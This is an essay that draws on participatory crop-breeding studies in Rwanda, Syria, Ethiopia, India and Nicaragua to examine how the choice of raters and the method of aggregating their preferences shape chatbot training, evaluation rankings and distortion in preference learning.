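The beans that farmers chose never grew in the same season as the beans that breeders chose. Each trial compared the new beans with a local mixture grown alongside them, which removes some of the effect of the weather, but some seasons may still suit new varieties better than others. The farmers' gains were significant only in the two February-to-July seasons, and the breeders' beans were grown in only one such season. The gap is wide enough that the farmers probably chose better, but the size of their advantage is unknown.

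Even if the women wanted a bigger harvest, just as the breeders did, they may have known better how to get one. Each woman had the advantage of choosing for soil she knew, whereas the breeders were choosing a few varieties for everybody. Sperling and colleagues note that the women treated yield at the station as only one clue to how a bean would do in harsher conditions at home.

Sperling's team also tested whether farmers' judgments were repeatable. In 1991, a group of farmers scored 16 varieties in six repeated plantings. They scored clearly good and clearly bad yielders consistently, but were less consistent on the varieties in between, where a second opinion is most likely to change the selection. The team later set up a stricter experiment with the standard breeding program as the control and planned to study adoption in 1995, but the genocide of 1994 intervened.

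### Height and earliness depend on the site

Ceccarelli's slides include the heights of barley that a farmer and a breeder each chose in two places in Syria, in centimeters:

| | Research station | Dry farm field |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all entries | 77.5 | 39.6 |
| Farmer's picks | 71.1 | 45.1 |
| Breeder's picks | 71.8 | 42.8 |

At the station, the farmer and the breeder both chose plants about 6 centimeters shorter than average. In the dry field, both chose plants taller than average, by 5.5 centimeters for the farmer and 3.2 for the breeder. Both preferences reversed with the site, and the remaining difference between the two people is small enough that the farmer's stricter selection could explain it. Both preferences make sense, because tall barley tends to fall over where it grows well, while in a drought the crop may be too short to provide much straw.

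Many projects compare what breeders choose at the station with what farmers choose at home. Here, that comparison would have shown the breeder choosing short plants and the farmer choosing tall ones. An organizer might have credited the difference to farmer participation, even though most of it would have appeared if the breeder had chosen plants in the dry field.

In Jordan's dry areas, farmers and breeders both gave high scores to tall barley. In wetter areas they disagreed, with farmers preferring short barley and breeders still favoring tall. But the breeder in Syria had adjusted to each site much as the Jordanian farmers did, so not all breeders favor tall plants everywhere. And if tall plants yielded more in Jordan's dry areas, farmers there may have favored them as a side effect of selecting for yield.

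The value of earliness also depends on the site, because an early crop can ripen before the rains stop. Gesesse, Nigir and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics-driven breeding for local adaptation of durum wheat*, tested this on 1,200 experimental wheat lines at three places in Ethiopia. Local farmers walked the fields in groups of five men or five women. At each plot they answered "how much do you like this plot?" with a score from 1 to 5, which researchers call overall appreciation.

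Gesesse and colleagues turned the scores into pairwise comparisons, so that a line scored 4 beat a line scored 3. They then fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each line a "worth" and predicts choices with the same formula as a chatbot's reward model, using the logarithm of worth in place of the reward. Technicians had also measured the plants, so the researchers could check which traits went with high worth.

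Farmers' preferences differed by site. At Geregera, where drought often comes at the end of the season, farmers strongly preferred plants that flowered early, and higher yield was not their priority. At Kulumsa, where the wheat yielded most, they favored high yield and total plant matter as well as early flowering. At Adet, plant height and short ears mattered more. A different group of farmers judged each site, so the contrast could partly reflect differences between the groups.

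The date of the visit could also explain this. Farmers scored the plots when about half had begun to flower, so early lines already had visible ears, while late lines had little yet to appeal to them. An earlier study at Geregera suggests that timing matters. In *Joining smallholder farmers' traditional knowledge with metric traits to select better varieties* (Mancini, Kidane and colleagues, 2017), 60 farmers at two sites scored 400 wheats, mostly traditional varieties, as the grain was ripening. Each farmer held five seeds in a closed hand and, at a signal, showed how many points a plot deserved, so nobody could copy a neighbor.

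These farmers listed earliness among the traits they valued most, but their scores for earliness correlated little or not at all with their overall scores, which followed the look of the ears very closely. Mancini and colleagues suggest that farmers saw earliness as determining whether there would be a harvest at all, not how good the wheat was. The researchers would have given earliness a large weight if they had relied only on the list, and almost none if they had used only the overall scores.

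### What farmers see besides yield

Gesesse and colleagues also measured how consistently farmers judged the wheat. The broad-sense heritability of farmers' overall appreciation was 0.45, close to the 0.49 for grain yield, so their opinions of a line were almost as repeatable as measurements of its yield. Broad-sense heritability also counts genetic differences that parents do not reliably pass on.

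Farmers' appreciation scores correlated with yield at 0.41 to 0.66, depending on the site and the group of farmers. Squaring these figures shows that yield could account for 17 to 44 percent of the variation in scores. Some of the rest is noise, and some reflects other traits. The researchers also found a stretch of DNA on chromosome 6B that was associated with farmers' scores but with none of the traits the technicians had measured, so farmers may have been responding to something that nobody recorded.

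At Geregera, farmers also tended to prefer lines whose yields varied less from site to site (correlation −0.29), a trait that would be valuable where harvests are uncertain. Farmers at the two more productive sites showed no such tendency.

Gesesse and colleagues then tried to predict yield from farmers' opinions. Using the 400 older wheats, they trained statistical models that estimate a plant's performance from its DNA, one on measured yields and another on farmers' scores. When they tested the models on the 1,200 new lines, the one trained on yield could not usefully predict yield across the sites. The one trained on farmers' scores could, but its accuracy, the correlation between predicted and actual yields, was only 0.09. When they trained on the new lines and tested on the older wheats, the accuracies were 0.02 for yield and 0.11 for farmers' scores.

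The researchers call it striking that farmers' appreciation predicted yield better than yield did. They suggest that farmers may look at traits such as grain size that are more heritable than yield, or may draw on many seasons' experience, while the technicians had only a few harvests to go on. Some evidence supports the idea that farmers see something more stable than one year's yield. Kidane, Mancini and colleagues (2017) analyzed the earlier trial in *Genome Wide Association Study to Identify the Genetic Base* and found that men's overall scores for the same wheats correlated at 0.585 between the two sites, compared with 0.424 for yields.

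But an accuracy of 0.09 means the predictions accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in yield. At Kulumsa, the predictions tended to favor lines that did badly. This evidence does not justify replacing yield trials with farmers' scores, and Gesesse and colleagues do not recommend doing so.

No breeders scored the plots. The study shows that farmers look at more than yield, but breeders do too, and finding out whether they look at different traits would require comparing the two groups.

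### Traits that matter after the harvest

A project in eastern India had farmers and breeders rank the same 13 to 25 finished or nearly finished rice varieties by eye at several sites. Their average rankings agreed well in about two-thirds of the trials, particularly where severe conditions had made the good and bad varieties easy to tell apart. In *Farmer participatory breeding and participatory varietal selection in eastern India*, Paris, Singh and colleagues found little evidence of major differences in how the two groups rated standing plants. They doubted that having farmers do the early visual selection would make the resulting varieties much more acceptable. Some of the disagreement in the other trials may have come from guesswork, since farmers had trouble ranking varieties that looked alike.

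However, when the researchers asked farmers what they wanted from rice, many named traits that a breeder ranking plots by eye would miss. Poor families wanted leftover rice to stay soft. In one area of Orissa, farmers sow black gram, a pulse, into the standing rice, so they rejected varieties whose dense roots kept it from establishing. In drought-prone areas, some growers kept traditional varieties with a purple stem base because the color helped them tell young rice from weeds. Paris and colleagues report that breeders agreed fairly well with farmers on plant traits but overlooked many quality traits. Laboratory tests did not make up for this, because their results did not match farmers' judgments of the cooked rice.

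Barley farmers in North Africa and Syria also considered uses that breeders did not normally select for. Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues, in *Farmer participation in barley breeding in Syria, Morocco and Tunisia*, found that grain yield was by far the farmers' most common criterion, but that farmers also looked at the amount and color of the straw and at the leaves, because they feed barley to their animals. The breeder and the farmers chose many of the same entries in Morocco but very few of the same ones in Syria and Tunisia. The low overlap does not prove that their goals differed, since yields at the stations were a poor guide to yields on farms.

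The same study found one trait, disease resistance, that breeders valued and farmers almost entirely neglected. Participation could therefore make a variety worse if farmers replaced breeders altogether. But farmers may select for resistance without calling it that. In *Participatory diagnosis as an essential part of participatory breeding*, Trutmann (1996) found that farmers in Rwanda and neighboring countries blamed several bean diseases on certain kinds of rain. They avoided very leafy plants, which trap moisture and rot, and so selected against some diseases. Ethiopian wheat farmers did name disease resistance, and some of the groups that Mancini and colleagues interviewed put it near the top of their lists. In Rwanda, Sperling's team had a plant pathologist remove the most disease-prone beans before farmers saw the rest, so farmers could choose freely without having to detect a disease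 that might not be present that season.

The best evidence that farmers will trade yield for other traits comes from a study of sorghum breeding in Nicaragua. In *Comparing decentralized participatory breeding with on-station conventional sorghum breeding in Nicaragua*, Trouche, Aguirre Acuña and colleagues (2011) started from two genetically mixed populations and compared selection by farmers on farms, by a breeder on farms, and by a breeder at the research station. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of who selects, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of where the selection happens.

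After two rounds, the breeder's selections from the station generally yielded the most, even under farm conditions. The farmers' selections did better on an index that combined earliness, height, grain size and yield. The breeder's selections from the farms did well on neither measure. So moving the breeder to the farm did not produce the balance of traits that farmers achieved there. In Syria, by contrast, a change of site alone had reversed a breeder's preference for height.

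In a second paper with the same main title, Trouche, Lançon and colleagues (2012) compared the three methods across three breeding programs. Local farmers liked the farmers' selections best, and those selections had better-looking grain and a better plant type. They also scored higher on a second index, which combined field performance with farmers' opinions of the finished lines. That result is partly circular, because an index that counts farmers' approval will favor plants that farmers chose. Their lower yield is more persuasive, because a measure that favors farmers' choices would not explain it. But no farmers selected plants at the station, so the project cannot show whether they would have kept the same priorities there.

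### Farmers also differ from one another

In the Syrian trial, farmers' choices on their own fields were more varied than the breeder's choices anywhere, partly because nine people's short lists will overlap less than one person's long lists. But the farmers' choices were less varied at the stations, where they all looked at the same plots, so local conditions explain some of the variety and individual taste some of the rest. In Rwanda, only 5 of 19 bush beans appealed to every group, though the participating communities lived within about 50 kilometers of each other. The most important difference among these places may have been soil fertility.

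Income also affects which traits farmers prefer. In one district of Uttar Pradesh, Paris and colleagues found that lower-caste farmers with little land preferred coarse rice, which digests slowly and keeps people feeling full. Higher-caste farmers with more land preferred slender grains, which sell for a higher price. A breeder who averaged the two groups' preferences might produce a medium grain that suited neither group.

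Men and women often agreed while the crop was in the field. In the large Ethiopian trial, the top 5 percent for each group contained about 60 lines. The two groups had 26 of these lines in common, while about three would be expected by chance. In the Indian project, men's and women's rankings agreed closely before the harvest but diverged after it.

Men's and women's trait preferences differ according to the work they do. Indian women from poor farming households did most of the weeding and post-harvest work, and they valued rice that competes with weeds, threshes easily and loses little in milling more than men did. In Raipur, women consistently named the quantity and quality of straw as important, while men never mentioned it. At one of Mancini and colleagues' Ethiopian sites, women listed four uses for wheat, including flatbread, beer and toasted grain, while men mentioned only "food preparation".

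A field visit at flowering time may record women's preferences less well than men's. Gesesse and colleagues found a heritability of 0.54 for men's appreciation scores and 0.32 for women's. Women may have cared more about qualities they could not yet see, which left them with less information for scoring. Alternatively, women's preferences may have differed across the three sites, which would also lower the figure. A breeder who gave women's scores less weight because they seemed less reliable would shift the objective toward what men value.

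Inviting women does not guarantee that their knowledge reaches the breeder, either. When Sperling's project let Rwandan communities choose their own experts, male officials controlled some of the choices. One community sent the government agronomist's sister and the wife of a local leader. The researchers felt that some representatives were neither well informed nor typical of the people they spoke for. A women's cooperative that ran its own selection had multiplied more than a tonne of seed before other communities had made much progress.

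### Which traits changed

The common claim that farmers shift a program's favored traits is true of some traits and doubtful for others:

| Trait | Did farmers and breeders select differently? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grain yield | Seldom; in Nicaragua, farmers ended up with less of it and a better balance of other traits | Fairly strong, from several crops and countries |
| Height | Yes in wetter parts of Jordan; hardly at all in the Syrian figures | Moderate; the site matters at least as much as the selector |
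| Earliness | Farmers in dry places may want more of it | Weak, because no breeders scored the Ethiopian wheat |
| Straw, cooking and processing | Yes | Strong for what farmers say they want, weaker for what they pick in the field |
| Disease resistance | Farmers gave it much less weight in barley | Moderate; they may select for it indirectly |

Farmers and breeders tend to prefer similar plants when they judge a standing crop. But if farmers also cook the rice, feed the straw to their animals and sow the next crop into the stubble, they can reject varieties for reasons the breeder had not thought to measure. A breeder who wants farmers to change the objective should therefore ask them to use the crop as well as judge it in the field.

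## Whose feedback trains the model, and how disagreement is combined

In the Syrian barley trials, a breeder and farmers selected from the same plots. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to have different groups of people rate the same answers, train a model on each group's ratings and compare what the models write. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Changing the raters changed the models slightly, but less than changing how the researchers combined the ratings.

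### Training on one group's ratings at a time

The participants rated answers to questions about gender, some of them openly hostile to women. A small chatbot without safety training had written the answers, sometimes after being told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant scored five answers for toxicity, stereotyping, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers.

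People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85 percent of the time, and some of the disagreement followed group lines:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity −18%, stereotyping −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity +28%, emotional awareness +27% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity +58%, emotional awareness +44% |
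| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | Helpfulness −41% |

Group differences look larger as odds than as percentages of people. If a woman has a 50 percent chance of calling an answer toxic, an otherwise similar man has a 45 percent chance. Only seven of the 70 group differences that Ali and colleagues estimated were statistically significant, and Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

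The researchers then took equal numbers of ratings from two groups at a time and trained seven open models on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers. On a 100-point scale, the models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 5.0 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings did so 4.7 points more often than those trained on Black participants'. Each change was confined to the quality the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no measurable effect on emotional awareness.

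Two of these results seem counterintuitive. Black and conservative participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps when raters are satisfied with more answers, training does less to steer the model away from weak ones. Or GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may be closer to the judgments of White and liberal raters, in which case Black users might find the lower-scoring model more emotionally aware. Ali and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the finished models, so the scores show that the models differ, but not which group each one would serve better.

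The experiment was also not repeated with new samples of women and men. Its results were consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same two groups of people. Models trained on feedback from a second sample of women might have differed from the first women's models as much as the men's did. People within each group disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.38 for toxicity in each group.

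### Majority votes, averages and rating scales

When three people give an answer three different scores, someone has to decide how to use those scores in training. Ali and colleagues compared five ways to do this with the toxicity ratings. The last column shows how much training changed the models' toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | What training receives | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
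| Keep everything | Every rating, as a separate example | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean score, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common score, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that developers should keep, and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is harder to reconcile with the result for averaging, which merges the dissenters' ratings with everyone else's and still did almost as well as keeping every rating. Like majority voting, averaging leaves only one score per answer, so the number of training examples cannot explain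 much of the gap between majority voting and keeping every rating. An average preserves the degree of approval. If three raters give scores of 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2, while the majority vote is 1 regardless of the third rater's score.

Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment because, with about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, there was often no majority and chance decided the result. This may be why it did hardly better than using one rater's score. With thirty raters per answer, the gap might be much smaller.

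The researchers also merged the five-point ratings into three categories, and then into two by dropping the neutral ones. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the full scale, 0.225 with three categories and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was about 22 percent larger with the full scale than with two categories. Because every participant had rated on five points, the experiment measured the effect of discarding detail after collecting it. People asked a yes-or-no question from the start may answer differently.

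Because all these experiments used the same toxicity score, their effects can be set side by side:

| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.034 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes-or-no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |

(For the last row, the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.)

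An organizer who recruits a varied panel and leaves the rest to the engineers may therefore be giving them the larger decisions. However, the order in the table comes from one study of one subject. The models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and were "uncensored" versions whose toxicity had plenty of room to fall. In a commercial chatbot that is seldom toxic, all four differences could shrink, and not necessarily in proportion. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of two human experts 85 percent of the time, but on only 50 answers.

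### Training on a representative panel

Experiments like this need a record of who each rater is, which public preference datasets seldom include. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is an exception. It links people's scores for chatbot answers to their age, religion, education and other details, and later researchers have used it to test recruitment methods without recruiting new raters.

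Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM to imitate a citizens' assembly. They drew a panel of 145 by lottery from its 1,394 raters, using quotas to make the panel resemble American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained one version of Llama, Meta's open model, on the panel's choices and another on all the raters' choices. They also trained a third version on all the raters' choices, but gave more weight to those the lottery was more likely to pick.

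For the test, GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on for an earlier project. The panel's model beat the model trained on everybody in 61.8 percent of comparisons, while the reweighted model did so in only 52.0 percent.

This difference is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. If the panel's model did well because the panel was representative, the reweighted model should have done about as well. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the panel's model still came first when the researchers shortened its training. The panel had supplied a tenth as many comparisons, and every model originally trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went over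 each comparison about 20 times and the full pool's model only twice. The result may also be luck, since they trained on a single panel. Training a model on each of five panels would show how much the result depends on the draw.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, with only 56 of its 145 members taking part from the United States. Yet on a test of rules written by Americans, its model beat one trained on PRISM's representative sample of 230 US raters in 57.6 percent of comparisons. Closer resemblance to the American public seems unlikely to explain that result.

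The 52.0 percent is therefore the safer estimate of what demographic balance achieved. It is better than chance (95 percent confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4), but even this small gain may have another cause. Unlike the ordinary method, the reweighted method also kept people who had rated many answers from counting for more than people who had rated few.

### Whether the best model depends on who is asked

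Developers also use people's choices to rank finished models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested whether the ranking depends on which population is asked. For their project, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots and then said which was better.

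Age affected the rankings most. Across 28 models, a model's rank within one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6 percent probability of being the best. Careful sampling therefore probably wouldn't have changed which model a company picked as the best, but it might have changed a company's choice between two models in the middle of the table.

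Places in a ranking can exaggerate disagreement. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference could move one of them several places. Because participants chose their own topics, older and younger people may also have judged different conversations. The same problem arises when farmers and breeders select crops in different fields. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

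*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures how often two groups of voters prefer opposite models, and finds substantial differences between groups on LMArena, a public site for comparing models. In the part of the HUMAINE data it analyzes by ethnicity, the largest group cast 62 percent of the votes and the smallest cast 6 percent. A ranking that counted those votes equally would mostly reflect the largest group's opinion.

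Some studies find no demographic differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 550 people choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. Choices were consistent across demographic groups, including age and gender, even though individuals disagreed and the ten people who judged a dilemma sometimes split evenly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier system that predicted individual people's ratings better than text-only systems did, but gained nothing from the raters' demographics.

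In these studies, different rater characteristics mattered for different tasks. Age affected overall preference among chatbots, while gender, but not age, had a significant effect on toxicity ratings. An organizer who sets quotas by habit may balance a panel on characteristics that don't affect the ratings. A small pilot, with a few dozen people from each group rating the same answers, would be a cheap way to find out beforehand which characteristics matter.

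### Demographic samples and affected users

These studies recruited and paid members of the public, usually with attention to age, gender, ethnicity or politics. None recruited people because they would use the trained model or be affected by its decisions. Reports of such work often refer to "users" or "society" as if a sample of the population were the same thing.

The general public and the people a system affects overlap a good deal for a general-purpose chatbot, since almost any adult may use one, but they can be nearly separate for a system with a narrower purpose. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the workers who rate a model's outputs from its end users, and both from people it affects indirectly. Its example is a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctors are the end users, and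 the patients may never see the model, although a mistake in a note can change their treatment. A thousand adults selected to match the census might include no doctors or patients from a clinic that uses the model. They could say whether a note was polite, but they would struggle to notice that it had left out the symptom that worried the patient most.

Demographic labels can also miss parts of a rater's background that affect their judgment. In *"Label from Somewhere"* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowd workers judged the fairness of short texts and explained which parts of their background had influenced them. The relevant parts changed from one text to the next, and several often mattered together. Some workers drew on personal experience, while others tried to imagine how somebody else would see the text. A woman of 34 might judge one text as a woman and the next as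 a former tenant, but a dataset that records only age and gender would not show that she had been a tenant. However, participants spent an average of 32 minutes judging two texts and explaining their judgments, a pace that would be impractical for the tens of thousands of comparisons that preference training often uses.

Breeding projects usually recruit people who grow the crop. The Rwandan bean experts took part because they grew beans, and nobody checked whether they matched the population. This became a problem when officials sent their own relatives. Quotas help with this problem, so the two methods work best together. The clinic would first recruit among its own patients, then make sure that the volunteers were not all young, fluent in English and in good health.

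### How pooling can erase a group

Even with the right people on the panel, combining their choices can lose what some of them want. Suppose a chatbot can comment on people's writing bluntly or gently. Seventy percent of users value the blunt answer 1 unit more than the gentle one, and 30 percent value the gentle answer 4 units more than the blunt one. Each user's choice follows the standard formula for reward models.

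| | Share of users | Value of blunt answer | Value of gentle answer | Chance of choosing blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Minority | 30% | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| All users | 100% | 0.7 on average | 1.2 on average | 52% |

The pooled figure is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517. A reward model fitted to these choices gives the blunt answer a slightly higher score, although the gentle one is worth much more on average.

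This happens because a choice can express only so much. The minority care four times as strongly, but they can't choose the gentle answer more than 100 percent of the time. Their choices lie 48 points from an even split and the majority's 23 points, so a preference four times as strong has only about twice the effect. In this example, the gentle answer has the higher average value whenever the minority exceeds 20 percent of users, but it wins the comparison only when they exceed about 32 percent. Between those figures, pooling picks the wrong answer. (This assumes that one person's unit is worth the same as another's, which no experiment can establish. Someone who rejects the assumption can still object that the minority's strong preference has almost disappeared from the result.)

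Keeping every vote weakens the push toward the blunt answer but does not solve the problem, because the 52 percent already includes every vote. If developers took a majority vote first, the data would show a unanimous preference for bluntness, whereas with all the votes the blunt answer leads by only 0.07 on the reward scale. The effect of this lead depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is blunt half the time, training with β at 1 raises this to 52 percent. With β at 0.1, the value that Sana and colleagues used, it rises to about two-thirds. With β at 0.01, the model is blunt 99.9 percent of the time, even though the data still include the votes against bluntness.

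*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out what pooled comparisons optimize in general. When people's values differ, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the share of its comparisons that each answer wins. An answer's score therefore depends on which answers it is compared with. In the example, adding a third, gushing answer changes which of the first two ranks higher. The majority dislike the new answer, placing it 3 units below the gentle one, and the minority place it halfway between the other two. If raters see all pairs equally often, the gentle answer now wins 71 percent of its comparisons and the blunt one 62 percent, so the reward model ranks the gentle one higher, even though nobody's opinion of those two has changed. Whoever chooses the candidate answers thus has some influence over which group wins.

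Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by "distortion", the highest average value a method could have achieved divided by the average value it did achieve. If the chatbot always gives the blunt answer, the distortion in the first example is 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7. They prove that some distortion is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. With preferences as strong as those in the example, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1 for every population. The reason is easiest to see when the minority make up 32.4 percent. The votes then split evenly, so they don't show that the gentle answer is worth nearly twice as much.

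Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee, about 4.3 for preferences of this strength, even when the trained model can differ from the starting model without limit. When training has to stay close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with the strength of people's preferences. This can happen if raters mostly compared answers with one common alternative that the starting model seldom writes. The rewards then reflect how each answer did against that alternative, even though training has to choose among the other answers.

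Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee, but it also picks the blunt answer when the only alternative is the gentle one, because the blunt answer wins the vote. To find out that the minority care more, developers need information that a single choice doesn't contain. They can ask how much better one answer is, which may be part of why Ali and colleagues' five-point scale did better than yes-or-no, although people use such scales differently. They can also collect several comparisons from each person and keep them together, so that they can tell a consistent minority from random noise. Ali and colleagues cite research that modeled each rater separately and recovered minority views that majority voting had lost, though someone must still decide what the chatbot will do with those views.

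Public leaderboards have the same weakness. LMArena fits a single reward scale to the votes of people with very different tasks, so the top-ranked model may not give those people the most value on average. Gölz and colleagues add that the ranking depends on which models the site pairs, and it pairs new and highly ranked models more often.

### One model for everyone or several

If the chatbot could be blunt with the majority and gentle with the minority, the average value would be 1.9, compared with 1.2 for being gentle with everyone and 0.7 for being blunt with everyone. Breeders can also give different groups different things. Each Rwandan community could take home the beans it wanted, and a breeder in Uttar Pradesh can offer both coarse and slender rice.

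In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested the equivalent for preference training, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings. One method learned a single coffee-serving policy for everyone, and another learned a policy that could depend on age, gender, expertise, having children and working from home. They then used other people's ratings to measure how far each group fell short of the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. The figures are distortions for the group that fared worst, so 1 means no group could have done better with a fixed mix.

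| How the policy serves coffee | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| By group | 1.08 |
| At random | 1.12 |
| One policy for all, from Nash learning | 1.28 |

The single policy raised average satisfaction above that of random serving but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, an AI model playing sixteen different characters rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 when the answer depended on the group and 1.36 when it did not. Random serving did worst, at 1.74, partly because two of the explanations were wrong.

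People belong to many groups at once, which complicates training. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with too few members to learn from. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by learning one policy per group and blending those that apply to a given user. They prove that the blend does nearly as well as possible for every group whose members share a favorite answer. Policies for small groups still improve slowly, because a group with 5 percent of the users supplies only 50 of every 1,000 comparisons. And if group membership does not predict what people prefer, blending group policies has no better guarantee than using one policy for all. Given the null results on demographics, dividing people by age or gender would have achieved little for the dilemmas that Taubenfeld and colleagues used.

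Serving by group also requires the developer to know who belongs to which group, and it gives people their group's favorite even when they prefer something else. Users could instead choose for themselves, as farmers do when offered several varieties. A chatbot with a setting for blunt or gentle comments would reach the same average value of 1.9 without asking anyone's age. Users can also switch to another company's chatbot, but that may not give them much variety. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that on dilemmas where people split almost evenly, ten models from different families still agreed with one another more than 83 percent of the time on average.

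Some decisions cannot be divided among groups in this way, because one group's choice affects people outside it. Neighboring families can grow different kinds of rice without affecting each other, and so can users who want blunt or gentle comments each get what they asked for. But if some users want a chatbot that will help them write threatening letters, giving them their own version does nothing for the people who receive the letters. Those people are affected users too, and they would have no say in either version.

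## Where people judge, and what they can choose from

When a breeding program brings in farmers, it often also moves selection from the research station to the farm, so any improvement may come from the move. In Syria, Ceccarelli and colleagues separated the two changes. In 1997 a breeder and farmers selected barley both at stations and in farmers' fields, and in 1998 the researchers grew the selections again. Where the barley was selected affected the 1998 results more than who selected it. The breeder's and the farmers' choices differed in several traits but seldom in grain yield.

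Growing the selections again the next year, in different ground, removed any advantage from a good patch of soil. The weather of 1998 could still have suited some selections more than others.

Suppose the breeder and the farmers each select in both places, and researchers then measure how much more the selections yield on farms than unselected barley does. These invented figures are in kilograms per hectare:

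| | Selected at the station | Selected on farms |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder | 100 | 200 |
| Farmers | 120 | 240 |

As with the height of the Syrian barley, comparing the breeder at the station with farmers at home exaggerates the farmers' contribution. The total difference is 140, but the breeder would have gained 100 of that just by moving to the farms. Replacing the breeder with farmers adds only 20 at the station and 40 on the farms. A company makes the same mistake if it compares staff who read a chatbot's answers on a rating screen with customers who use the chatbot for their own work, then attributes the whole difference to the customers.

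### Precision at the station, relevance on the farm

Breeders like research stations because uniform soil and careful management make genetic differences easier to see, which tends to raise heritability. Farms have the advantage of being where the crop will have to grow. *Efficiency of Plant Breeding* (Ceccarelli, 2015) gives a formula for weighing these two advantages against each other.

It follows from the response formula, R = h²S. If the selected plants are i standard deviations above average, then S = iσ, where σ is the trait's standard deviation. Since h² is the genetic share of the variance, hσ equals σ(g), the standard deviation of the genetic differences. The response is therefore

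R = i × h × σ(g)

A breeder who selects on farms gets this response with the farm's h. A breeder who selects at a station uses the station's h, but only part of the gain carries over. That part depends on r, the genetic correlation between the two settings. If r is 1, the lines with the best genes for the station are also the best for the farm. If it is 0, success at the station tells the breeder nothing about the farm, and if it is negative, selecting at the station makes the crop worse on farms. For the same intensity of selection i,

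progress on farms from selecting at a station ÷ progress from selecting on farms = r × h(station) / h(farm)

Suppose heritability (h²) is 0.6 at the station and 0.3 on farms. The ratio of the two h values is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Multiplying this by an r of 0.8 gives 1.13, so selecting at the station brings 13 percent more progress on farms than selecting on the farms. If r is 0.4, the product is 0.57, so selecting at the station brings little more than half as much progress. The two approaches bring equal progress when r is about 0.71.

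Correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 are common between high-yielding stations and low-yielding farms, according to Ceccarelli. For selection at the station to outperform selection on the farm at those values, the station's h (the square root of heritability) would have to be 5 to 10 times the farm's, so its heritability would have to be 25 to 100 times as high. Since heritability cannot exceed 1, this could happen only if heritability in the farm trials were close to zero.

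Breeders can make a farm trial more precise by growing each line in more plots. If the non-genetic variation comes from differences between plots, using four farm plots per line instead of one raises heritability from 0.3 to 0.63. Extra plots at the station don't raise r. Ceccarelli would plant fewer copies of each line in each place and use more places, because modern statistical methods can correct for patches of good and bad soil.

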